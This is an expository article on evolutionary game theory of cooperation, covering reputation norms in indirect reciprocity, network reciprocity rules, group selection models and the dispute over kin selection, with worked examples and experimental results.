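Standing is one of many possible norms. In 2004 Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all those in which observers judge a donor by what it did, its previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each of these can take two values, which makes eight situations. Observers can call the donor good or bad in each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible norms. A donor can help or refuse in each of the four pairings of its own reputation with the recipient's, so there are 2⁴, or 16, rules for when to help. Together,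 the norms and rules make 4,096 combinations.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. They looked for combinations whose users earn nearly b − c per round despite occasional mistakes, and which resist any mutant that helps in different situations, as long as wb exceeds c, where w is the chance that a player has another round, with a new partner. Only eight combinations met these criteria, and they became known as the leading eight. Their ways of judging agree on five of the eight situations.

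| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor who helps becomes | Donor who refuses becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

The five fixed entries follow from what cooperation requires. Donors must earn a better reputation by helping good recipients than by refusing them, or they would have no reason to help. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient must stay good, which rules out image scoring. A bad donor must be able to recover by helping a good recipient, because otherwise every mistake would be permanent and eventually hardly anyone would have a good reputation. The other three entries matter less because bad players are rare. Each can take either of two values, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

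Under all eight strategies, every donor helps good recipients, and a good donor refuses to help bad ones. Under two of them, a bad donor also helps bad recipients, because helping restores its reputation and refusing does not.

Standing and stern judging are both among the leading eight. Under stern judging, unlike standing, a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that this norm evolves in a model with competition between groups. Under both norms, with b = 3, c = 1 and long lives, discriminators must make up about a third of the population before they do better than defectors. The leading eight can therefore maintain cooperation but don't explain how it begins.

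Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, extended the search to norms that also change the recipient's reputation and norms that assign reputations probabilistically. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, then characterized every evolutionarily stable norm for populations that share their assessments but make various kinds of errors. This result includes the leading eight as a special case and makes the theory fairly complete for shared reputations.

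### When people disagree

Two people who watch the same event may interpret it differently. In a 2018 article on private and noisy information, Hilbe and colleagues showed that people can then disagree about who has a good reputation, and cooperation can fall, even if everyone uses the same norm.

Suppose everyone considers Ana good except Eve, who misread something Ana did. If Dan helps Ana, most people consider him good, but under stern judging Eve considers him bad for helping someone she considers bad. If Eve refuses to help Ana, she believes she is justified, but everyone else considers her bad. Each meeting can thus turn a disagreement about one person into a disagreement about another.

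A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Imagine a large population of stern judges who all start with good reputations. Everyone acts as a donor once per round while everyone else watches, and each observer assigns the wrong reputation with probability ε. After n rounds, the chance that two people agree about a third is

(1 + (1 − 2ε)²ⁿ)/2.

With ε = 1%, they agree 83% of the time after ten rounds, 57% after 50 and 51% after 100, which is almost no better than chance. By then players help each other only about half the time. Defectors receive help just as often and never lose c by helping, so they do better.

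Standing is less fragile. Under this norm, Eve would still consider Dan good after he helped Ana, so her mistake would not spread in that way. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) noted that the leading eight had failed to sustain cooperation in earlier simulations with private opinions. Its mathematical analysis found that a simple form of standing can nevertheless be evolutionarily stable, but stern judging cannot. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) applied a similar approach to all eight norms. They described each person by their self-assessment and by the share of the population that considers them good.

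*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) identified the underlying problem by proving that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. The reason is close to Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. If Clara can't infer from her own opinion of Ana what others think of Ana, she also can't infer how they will judge her for refusing to help Ana, so she has no reason to treat Ana differently from anyone else. Whether cooperation can be stable therefore depends on how strongly opinions are correlated, which in turn depends on both the norm and how people get their information.

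### Ways to restore agreement

Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score can reduce disagreement. Suppose observers score people from 0 to 5 and help anyone with at least 3. If Eve misreads one of Ana's actions, she lowers Ana's score from 5 to 4 but still helps her. The next time Eve sees Ana help, she raises the score back to 5. With only two labels, the same mistake would have led Eve to refuse. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) found that such scores can correct errors and sustain cooperation when information is private and unreliable.

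*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) let both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. In this model, missing information mainly affected how fast the population settled, not whether cooperation was stable. Cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost if reputations responded weakly to behaviour or donors responded weakly to reputations.

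Observers can also wait for more evidence. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Michel-Mata and colleagues showed that private opinions can converge without an exchange of information if observers combine several observations and tolerate some bad actions. Suppose observers misread 5% of actions. Two observers who each judge a consistent helper by one action disagree 9.5% of the time. If each watches two actions and condemns the helper only when both look bad, they disagree 0.5% of the time. But under this rule each judges a consistent defector good almost 10% of the time, instead of 5%.

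*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examined versions of the leading eight in which people sometimes gave a good reputation to someone who deserved a bad one. This increased disagreement about reputations and let defectors invade. Occasionally helping people with bad reputations was useful in only a few cases. Randomly forgiving a defection, which repairs tit for tat so well, is therefore much less effective when other people are watching and judging.

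Sharing information is the most direct solution. If everyone adopts the same observer's verdict, the verdict may be wrong but nobody disagrees about it, so the results for the leading eight largely apply. Gossip and online ratings can bring people closer to agreement. But Rand and Nowak point out that leaving an honest rating takes time and mostly benefits others, so it is a form of cooperation that itself needs explaining. They suggest that people might also have to report truthfully to keep a good reputation.

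Donors can avoid helping defectors without refusing anyone, but only if they can choose whom to help. In a simulation in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), donors could help any member of their group, or nobody. Cooperation was almost complete, even with plain image scores, whereas random pairing produced the usual cycles of cooperation and defection. A donor who helps a cooperator instead of a defector still improves its own score, so discriminating no longer damages its reputation.

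### Experiments with reputations

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes how Claus Wedekind and Milinski tested indirect reciprocity in 2000 with eight groups of ten Swiss students. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. The students used pseudonyms, and the experimenters told them they would not meet the same person with the roles reversed. Before deciding, a donor saw all the recipient's earlier choices. Over the six rounds, a student would have gained 12 francs if everyone in the group always gave, and nothing if nobody gave.

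The students tended to give to those who had given to others. Rand and Nowak report that most people do the same in experiments of this kind, and that those who have helped well-behaved partners are especially likely to receive help. This suggests that people pay some attention to whom a person helped, as standing requires, as well as how often.

In another experiment that Rand and Nowak describe, people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Cooperation declined over time when players had no reputations, but stayed high when each player was labeled "good" or "bad" under a version of the standing norm, in which a good player had to defect against a bad one to stay good. Players could also buy and sell reputations, and they paid more for a good one in groups where it brought more help, so they evidently understood its value. But because the experimenters supplied both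 the norm and the labels, the players never had to agree on who deserved a good reputation, which is the hardest part in the models with private opinions.

Reputation also affects behaviour outside the laboratory. Rand and Nowak cite field experiments in which publishing donors' names increased blood donations and gifts to charity. In a Californian programme to prevent blackouts, incentives based on reputation brought in more participants than money did.

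People sometimes help a stranger because someone else has just helped them. This behaviour, known as upstream reciprocity, is harder to explain with the models. If people help because of what they have received, a defector is as likely to receive help as anyone else and avoids the cost of giving it, so selection favours defection. Rand and Nowak therefore treat upstream reciprocity as something that other mechanisms, such as direct reciprocity or reputation, must explain.

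## Cooperation on networks and in competing groups

Direct and indirect reciprocity require players who remember what others have done. Population structure can favour cooperation even when individuals have no memory and either always help or never help. The earlier calculation in which defectors took over assumed that everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else. If offspring stay close to their parents, or people copy those around them, cooperators tend to have other cooperators nearby and receive more help than defectors do. Some biologists regard this as kin selection.

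### Clusters on a lattice

In 1992 Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes how each player interacted only with its four or eight immediate neighbours. After every round, each site went to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours, so chance played no part once the game had started.

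The table shows why cluster size matters in the donation game. It considers square blocks of cooperators surrounded by defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours per player.

| Cooperators in the block | Their payoffs | Payoff of a defector beside the block | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 3 | The cooperator disappears |
| 4 | 2 each | 3 | All four disappear |
| 9 | 8 in the centre, 5 mid-side, 2 at the corners | 3 | The block grows to 13 |

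In the block of nine, every cooperator at the edge has a cooperating neighbour that scores more than any defector nearby, so none of them switches. The four defectors facing the middle of a side copy the cooperator that scores 5, and the 13 cooperators then form a diamond that neither grows nor shrinks. Along a long straight front, by contrast, cooperators at the edge get 5 and the defectors facing them get 3, so the front advances by one row per round.

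Defectors, by contrast, do worse when they cluster. A lone defector among cooperators gets a payoff of 12, and its four neighbours copy it. The defector in the middle then gets 0 and the other four get 9 each, so the average for the five is 7.2.

Nowak and colleagues report that such games can produce static or chaotically changing patterns, and that two strategies can coexist in space even when one would eliminate the other in a well-mixed population. But the outcome depends on the players' starting arrangement, so it is hard to say in general how large b must be.

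### Why fewer neighbours help

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found a general answer in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. In their model, individuals occupy the points of a fixed network. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours to receive b, and cannot help some and refuse others. At each step, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the vacancy, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Selection favours cooperation if

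b/c > k.

A lone cooperator placed at random is then more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, and a lone defector among cooperators is less likely. The derivation assumes weak selection, the same number of neighbours for everyone and a population much larger than k.

The simplest case is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. A lone cooperator's descendants always form a single unbroken cluster, which can grow or shrink only at its ends. When an individual at an end dies, one cooperator and one defector compete for its place. If the ring is long and the cluster is not very small, their payoffs are as follows.

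| Who dies | Competing cooperator | Competing defector | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector beside the cluster | b − 2c | 0 | 1 against 0 |
| The cooperator at the end | 2b − 2c | b | 4 against 3 |

In both cases the cooperator has the higher payoff if b exceeds 2c. A lone cooperator does worse because nobody helps it, and this matters more on a short ring. The exact threshold for b/c under weak selection, which accounts for the smallest clusters, is 2(N − 2)/(N − 4) on a ring of N individuals. This is 2.67 for ten individuals and 2.04 for a hundred.

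With more neighbours, clusters break into pieces and an exact calculation becomes much harder. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks how often each pairing of types occurs between neighbours but ignores larger patterns. Consider a cooperator and a defector that compete for a vacancy. The individual that died had helped both or neither, so it does not affect the comparison. Each competitor has k − 1 other neighbours, and under weak selection the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. The cooperator therefore receives b more in help, but loses c by helping each of its k neighbours. Its advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k. Each additional neighbour reduces this advantage by c.

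Nowak also expresses the result as one of the four-payoff games described earlier. On a network with k of at least three, the expected share of cooperators follows the replicator dynamics with these payoffs:

- cooperator with cooperator, b − c
- cooperator with defector, H − c
- defector with cooperator, b − H
- defector with defector, 0

where

H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

H measures the effect of local clustering. A cooperator's advantage over a defector is H − c against either type, so cooperators do better in every mixture if H exceeds c, which simplifies to b/c > k. Nowak's three tests therefore give the same condition for networks. With b = 5 and c = 1, H is 2.5 for three neighbours, 1.4 for four, 1 for five and 0.79 for six, so cooperators do better with three or four neighbours, tie with defectors at five and do worse at six.

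To check the rule, Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million simulations for each condition with 100 or 500 individuals and an average of two to ten neighbours. They included random networks and "scale-free" networks, in which a few individuals have many more neighbours than the rest. The rule was a good approximation for all the networks when k stood for the average number of neighbours, although b/c usually had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller populations and on irregular networks with many connections.

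### Who replaces whom

The rule depends on how individuals replace each other. Under birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator therefore competes with the defector next to it. On the ring, the cooperator at the end of a cluster gets b − 2c and the adjacent defector gets b. The defector is always ahead by 2c because it receives help from the cooperator it is competing with.

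The same problem arises when individuals have more neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive equal help on average, and only the cooperator loses payoff by helping, so no value of b/c is high enough to favour cooperation. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved that under weak selection this holds for any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

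When neighbours compete for a vacancy instead, the competitors are usually two steps apart because the vacancy lies between them. A cooperator can then benefit from neighbouring cooperators that do not also help its rival.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also considered imitation, in which a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with probabilities proportional to fitness. On a ring, suppose the defector beside a cluster reconsiders. The three candidates are the neighbouring cooperator with b − 2c, the neighbouring defector with 0, and the individual itself with b. Under weak selection, cooperation gains if the cooperator's payoff is above the average of the three:

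b − 2c > (2b − 2c)/3, which simplifies to b > 4c.

| Update rule | b/c must exceed | On a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compete for a random vacancy | k | 2 |
| A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour | k + 2 | 4 |
| A fit individual's offspring replaces a random neighbour | No value is enough | No value is enough |

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection on a long ring thus favours cooperators under only one of these three rules. The lattice example used a different rule, in which the highest scorer always wins. Large clusters of cooperators could advance under that rule even though b/c was 3, less than the number of neighbours each player had, which was four.

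The threshold also depends on which part of the process is considered. Minus van Baalen and David Rand had earlier studied lattices with empty sites, and their results imply that a few cooperators can begin to spread among defectors if b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1), or 5.33 for four neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that this condition describes when rare cooperators begin to increase, while their own covers the whole process until one type goes extinct.

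So the rule b/c > k does not hold for all populations on networks. To apply it to a species, a biologist would have to know whether neighbours compete to fill the openings left by deaths, as seedlings do when a fallen tree leaves a gap, or whether successful individuals push their neighbours out.

### Networks of any shape

Real networks have strong and weak ties, and some individuals have many more contacts than others. In 2017 Benjamin Allen and colleagues extended the theory to any such network. According to *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023), their formula gives the value that b/c must exceed for cooperation to evolve on any network whose ties run in both directions, whatever their strengths. A low threshold means that the network favours cooperation.

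The calculation uses random walks, in which two walkers start at different points and move at random along the ties until they meet. Each walk traces an individual's ancestry back in time, because each individual's strategy came from one of its neighbours. The sooner the walkers tend to meet, the more recently the two individuals had a common ancestor and the more likely they are to have the same strategy.

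The condition is simpler when every individual's tie strengths add up to the same total. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, showed that the network's influence can then be summarised by its "effective degree", or effective number of neighbours. Someone who spends most of their time with two close friends and occasionally sees ten acquaintances has far fewer than twelve effective neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had suspected that this would make cooperation easier in human networks, where most people have many contacts but few strong ties. The result still assumes weak selection and depends on the update rule.

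### Do networks help people cooperate?

Early experiments gave little support to the theory. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people contributed to funds they shared with their neighbours. The five networks ranged from separate cliques to a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions.

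A much larger experiment found no benefit either. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. They put 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network with between two and sixteen neighbours each. Each round, a student chose one action for all neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds and then more slowly to about 30%. In another series, the researchers shuffled everyone's neighbours every round, and cooperation was low from the start. The same students played both versions in sequence, so playing the first may have affected how they played the second.

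Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that most earlier experiments used payoffs too low for the number of neighbours. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, they arranged people in rings, with one, two or three neighbours on each side. As in the Spanish experiment, players chose one action for all their neighbours and then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

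In Rand and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and two neighbours each. In their online experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. There they tested all nine combinations of b/c at 2, 4 or 6 and the number of neighbours, k, at 2, 4 or 6. For the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, they also ran sessions in which they shuffled the players every round. The percentages in the table are calculated from their regressions for a session of average size.

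| Experiment | Fixed neighbours | Neighbours shuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, second half of the game | 76% | 58% |
| Online, last round, b/c above k | 53% | 42% |
| Online, last round, b/c equal to or below k | 36% | Not tested |

People playing online cooperated about equally often in the first round whether or not the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbours, k. With fixed neighbours, cooperation then levelled off in the second half of the game if b/c exceeded k and kept falling if it did not. Treatments where b/c equalled k ended with no more cooperation than those where it was lower, as the rule predicts.

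Cooperators also clustered together when b/c exceeded k, as the theory describes. The share of cooperators was on average 14 percentage points higher among a cooperator's neighbours than among a defector's, and this difference was close to zero in the other treatments. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was at or below k, but not when it was above.

### Why the experiments disagree

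A prisoner's dilemma with general payoffs has no single b and c, so Rand and colleagues used an equivalent condition,

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S) > k,

whose left side equals b/c in the donation game. By this measure, most of the earlier experiments failed the condition. Suri and Watts's game, for example, had an effective b/c of 2.67 and five neighbours. But the Spanish experiment met it, with a ratio of 17/3, or 5.67, against four neighbours on the lattice and an average of about three on the irregular network.

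Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for that exception. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so despite the number of students they had only two independent observations. The students may also have experimented more than older players. When a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators tries defecting, this breaks up the cluster and raises the b/c that cooperation requires.

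In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. Rand and colleagues calculated that at a rate of 5.1%, b/c must exceed about 5 for four neighbours. At 14.1%, b/c must exceed more than 6 under the same theory, which would be enough to explain the decline in the Spanish lattice. However, Rand and colleagues did not have evidence that the students experimented that often.

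A more basic difficulty is that the theory assumes people copy successful neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the students' choices did not depend on the payoffs they saw. Many were "moody conditional cooperators", who are more likely to cooperate when many of their neighbours have just cooperated, but mainly if they themselves cooperated in the previous round. The researchers concluded that networks have little influence on people who behave this way. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* adds that copying a successful neighbour makes little sense when that neighbour's surroundings differ from one's own.

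People could still behave as the rule predicts for other reasons. Rand and colleagues point out that if b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives more than it gives up. With b = 6, c = 1 and four neighbours, that cooperator gains 6 − 4 = 2. With b = 4 it breaks even, and with b = 2 it loses 2. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same threshold without imitating anyone. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated players who learned from their own results. Fixed networks increased cooperation when b/c was 6 and each player had two neighbours, but not when b/c was 2, which agrees with the experiments.

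Fixed neighbours also meet repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may explain part of the effect. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in many other games with fixed neighbours, which shows that repetition alone was not enough. But reciprocity should also work better when b/c is high and each player has few neighbours, because retaliating against one neighbour then harms fewer others. Their experiments are good evidence that fixed networks can help people cooperate under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation of why.

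Letting people leave defectors has a clearer effect on cooperation, but only if they can do so often. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation remained high when players could change their ties frequently but failed when they could rarely do so.

### Groups that grow and split

A population can also be structured into separate groups. Darwin wrote in 1871 that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other would defeat other tribes, and that this would be natural selection. But within each tribe, those who help less do better.

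In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Nowak proposed a simple model that shows when competition between groups outweighs competition within them. The population consists of m groups with at most n members each, and individuals play the donation game only with members of their own group.

1. An individual from anywhere in the population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring has the same strategy and joins the same group.
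2. If the group is still within its maximum size, nothing else happens.
3. If the group has become too large, it splits in two with a small probability p, and a random group dies out to make room.
4. If it does not split, a random member of the group dies.

Only individuals reproduce, but groups of cooperators have more offspring and so split more often. Splitting is rare, so by the time a group splits, one type has usually taken it over completely. A lone cooperator's descendants must therefore first take over their own group, and then that group's descendants must replace all the other groups.

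Both chances follow from one formula. If a type has a payoff advantage s in a population of size N, and selection is weak, its chance of taking over from a single copy is about

(1/N)[1 + ωs(N − 1)/2],

where ω is again the intensity of selection. Within a group of n, a cooperator's payoff is lower than a defector's by c + b/(n − 1), as in the well-mixed population at the start. Between groups, a group of cooperators has an advantage of b − c over a group of defectors. The two chances are

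- within the group, (1/n)[1 − ω(b + c(n − 1))/2]
- between groups, (1/m)[1 + ω(b − c)(m − 1)/2]

A neutral mutant would take over the whole population with probability 1/(nm). Under weak selection, the product of the two chances exceeds this if

(b − c)(m − 1) > b + c(n − 1), which simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With many groups, the condition is approximately Nowak's rule, b/c > 1 + n/m. The next table uses groups of up to ten, with b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 0.01. The middle columns compare a cooperator's chances with those of a neutral mutant.

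| Groups | Taking over its group | Its group replacing the others | Both | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6% | +4% | −2% | 4.33 |
| 7 | −6% | +6% | About 0 | 3 |
| 20 | −6% | +19% | +12% | 1.56 |

Larger groups make it harder for a cooperator to take over its group, while having more groups gives selection between groups more influence. The simple rule is too lenient when there are few groups. With these payoffs, it requires more than five groups, but the exact condition requires more than seven.

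### One game for both levels

Nowak derives the same rule by combining the two levels into a single game. Individuals play the donation game within their group. Groups don't interact with each other, so a group of cooperators always gets b − c and a group of defectors always gets nothing. Nowak multiplies the within-group payoffs by n and the between-group payoffs by m, then adds them.

| Player and opponent | Within groups, times n | Between groups, times m | Total for n = 10, m = 20, b = 3, c = 1 |
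|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | n(b − c) | m(b − c) | 60 |
| Cooperator with defector | −nc | m(b − c) | 30 |
| Defector with cooperator | nb | 0 | 30 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights reflect the fact that a strategy has to win first in a population of n individuals and then in a population of m groups. Against a cooperator, another cooperator does better than a defector if (n + m)(b − c) > nb. Against a defector, it does better if m(b − c) > nc. Both conditions simplify to

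b/c > 1 + n/m.

Whether cooperators do better therefore does not depend on how common they are. In the example, they score 30 more than defectors against either type. The method is correct only when selection is weak, groups rarely split, and both n and m are large.

### What migration does

Separate groups protect cooperators only while defectors stay out. If a defector moves into a group of cooperators, it receives more help than anyone else there, and its descendants may take over the group before it splits. Traulsen and Nowak found that with migration the condition becomes

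b/c > 1 + μ + n/m,

where μ is the average number of migrants that a group accepts during its lifetime. With 20 groups of up to ten, the threshold is 1.5 without migration, 2.5 with one migrant per group lifetime and 3.5 with two. At b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can therefore withstand one migrant but not two. Adding more groups cannot make up for this, because b/c must exceed 1 + μ however many there are.

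This condition is hard to meet because the model also requires groups to split rarely. If a group lasts for a hundred generations, even one migrant every twenty generations raises μ to 5 and the threshold above 6. Human groups that exchange members through marriage, or animal groups that young adults leave to breed elsewhere, would often exceed the limit if migrants moved at random and kept their old behaviour.

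*Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) instead modelled non-random migration, with individuals moving about in groups that repeatedly merge and break up. Simple local movements sorted them into groups with different shares of cooperators, and cooperation evolved under a wide range of conditions, even though individuals could not tell who was a cooperator.

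Defectors do not always harm cooperators in the long run. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (2026) models a population in which groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive, while defectors reproduce faster within each group. Under some conditions, cooperators persisted only because defectors had appeared. Traulsen and Nowak's rule cannot capture this effect because it only predicts which type will replace the other.

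## The dispute over kin selection and the independence of the five rules

Nowak lists kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection as separate rules. Many biologists regard all three as kin selection, because in each, cooperators receive help from other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Neighbours on a network and members of a group need not be close family, so this claim depends on a broader meaning of relatedness.

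### Relatedness without family trees

Hamilton first defined relatedness, r, by shared ancestry. Theorists now use it for any genetic similarity between helpers and those they help, as the philosophers of science Birch and Okasha (2015) explain in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*. Let p be 1 for an individual with a gene for helping and 0 for one without it, and let q be the share of its partners that carry the gene. Relatedness is the slope of the straight line that best predicts q from p:

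r = Cov(p, q)/Var(p).

When everyone either cooperates or defects, r equals the share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners minus the share among a defector's. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, r is −1/(N − 1), which is slightly negative because cooperators cannot be their own partners. Hamilton's expression rb − c then equals a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's, and this difference is negative, so cooperators die out.

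Groups can make r positive. Suppose that individuals play the donation game within groups of five, and that half of the groups contain four cooperators and the other half contain one. On average, 60% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 40% of a defector's, so r is 0.2 and cooperators do better if b/c exceeds 5. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) gives the general formula for groups of n,

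r = (nF − 1)/(n − 1),

where F is the share of the population's genetic variation that lies between groups. Here F is 0.36. If individuals joined groups at random, F would be about 1/n and r would be about zero.

### Two ways to divide the same change

In 1970 George Price, whose manuscript had led Maynard Smith to the ESS, published an equation for how selection changes a gene's share of the population. If there is no mutation and individuals pass on their genes without bias,

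average fitness × change in the gene's share = Cov(fitness, p).

Birch and Okasha describe two ways to divide this covariance. A kin selection analysis separates the effect of an individual's own gene from that of its partners' genes. A group selection analysis separates differences in fitness between groups from differences within them. The results for the groups of five, with c = 1, are as follows.

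| Part of the covariance | b = 3 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: cost of helping, −c × Var(p) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Kin selection: help from partners, rb × Var(p) | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Kin selection total | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Group selection: between groups | +0.18 | +0.45 |
| Group selection: within groups | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Group selection total | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The totals must agree, since both methods divide the same covariance. In 2007 Laurent Lehmann, Laurent Keller and colleagues used kin selection theory to derive Traulsen and Nowak's results for groups that grow and split. The kin selection method also works on networks where everyone has a different set of neighbours, whereas the group method requires groups that don't overlap.

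### The rule for a ring

Grafen published an inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a ring in 2007. A simplified calculation of this kind shows how the network rule b/c > k arises when everyone has two neighbours. Offspring stay close to their parents, so relatedness falls with distance. Suppose relatedness on a long ring is 0.99 between adjacent individuals and falls by 0.01 with each further place, to 0.98 at two places apart and 0.97 at three.

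Six individuals stand in the order P, Q, A, B, C, D, and A helps B. If neighbours compete for the place of an individual that dies, B competes with Q for A's place and with D for C's place. B's extra offspring therefore come at the expense of Q and D, whose average relatedness to A is 0.98. Since A's relatedness to B is 0.99, the help is worth 0.01b to A's gene. The cost reduces A's own offspring to the advantage of its competitors, P and C, which are both two places away. A's relatedness to itself is 1, so this loss is worth (1 − 0.98)c, or 0.02c. Helping spreads if

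0.01b > 0.02c, which simplifies to b/c > 2.

The threshold equals the number of neighbours, as in the network rule, and it would be the same if relatedness fell by a different small amount per place. On a short ring, relatedness falls a little less with each further place, so the threshold is higher there.

The result changes if a fit individual's offspring replaces a random neighbour. B's extra offspring now replace A or C, whose average relatedness to A is (1 + 0.98)/2, or 0.99, the same as B's. The benefit to B cancels out and only the cost remains, so no value of b/c is high enough to favour help, even though the relatedness between neighbours is 0.99. Selection for helping depends on the recipient being more closely related to the helper than the individuals it displaces are.

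These inclusive fitness calculations add up the effects of A's action on everyone, weighting each effect by the recipient's relatedness to A. The calculation for groups of five instead counted the help that each type received. Birch and Okasha note that the two approaches generally give the same answer about when a behaviour will evolve.

### Does shared arithmetic mean a shared mechanism?

In 2007 Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner divided explanations of cooperation into two classes, and on this view Nowak's five mechanisms reduce to two. Either helping increases the helper's own lifetime reproduction, or it increases the reproduction of others that carry the same gene. The first class includes direct and indirect reciprocity when partners meet at random, and the second includes kin selection, networks and group selection.

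Nowak accepted in 2006 that kin selection theory could be used to compare the mechanisms, but he took a different approach. One argument for keeping the mechanisms separate is that we can't tell from r alone why cooperators meet each other. An r of 0.2 might result from helping family members, from offspring that settle nearby or from groups that rarely exchange members. More migration between groups would undermine cooperation in the last case but might not affect animals that can recognize their siblings. Nowak's other rules include the numbers of neighbours, groups and group members, so they describe the population structure that produces r. On the ring, one also had to know who replaced whom before using relatedness to predict anything.

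Some authors also reject the claim that group selection and inclusive fitness are equivalent methods. The economist van Veelen (2020) argues in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* that not all group selection is kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of selection. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defends the equivalence of the two methods but denies that kin selection is simply selection between family groups, since kin selection can occur without group selection.

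Equivalent totals show that a biologist can use either method to calculate the same change, but not that the same events caused it. A biologist can reasonably say that networks and groups favour unconditional helpers for the same general reason, and still treat them as different population structures with different thresholds.

### The attack on inclusive fitness

In August 2010 Nowak, the mathematical biologist Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson published a much broader criticism of kin selection in *Nature*. They wrote about eusociality, in which workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce, as in ants, termites and some bees and wasps. Hamilton had explained this by the workers' relatedness to those they help. Woodford (2019) writes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the article was especially polarizing because Wilson had once been one of the theory's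 main proponents.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that inclusive fitness had no advantage over ordinary calculations of fitness and that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". They also presented a model of how eusociality evolves. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler had already argued that ecological conditions mattered more for the origin of eusociality than high relatedness within colonies.

*Nature* published five rebuttals in March 2011, including one whose 137 signatories accused the three of misunderstanding the theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Birch and Okasha report that studies of microbes, insects and vertebrates have confirmed the theory's basic prediction that organisms are more likely to help relatives at a cost to themselves. The theory has also helped to explain sex ratios and conflicts between workers and queens. In a separate reply, Gardner, West and Geoff Wild denied that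 Hamilton's rule required restrictive assumptions.

Nowak and his co-authors answered that versions of the rule broad enough to avoid such assumptions had "no explanatory power for theory or experiment". In an online statement in June 2011, they wrote that all their main points "stand unrefuted".

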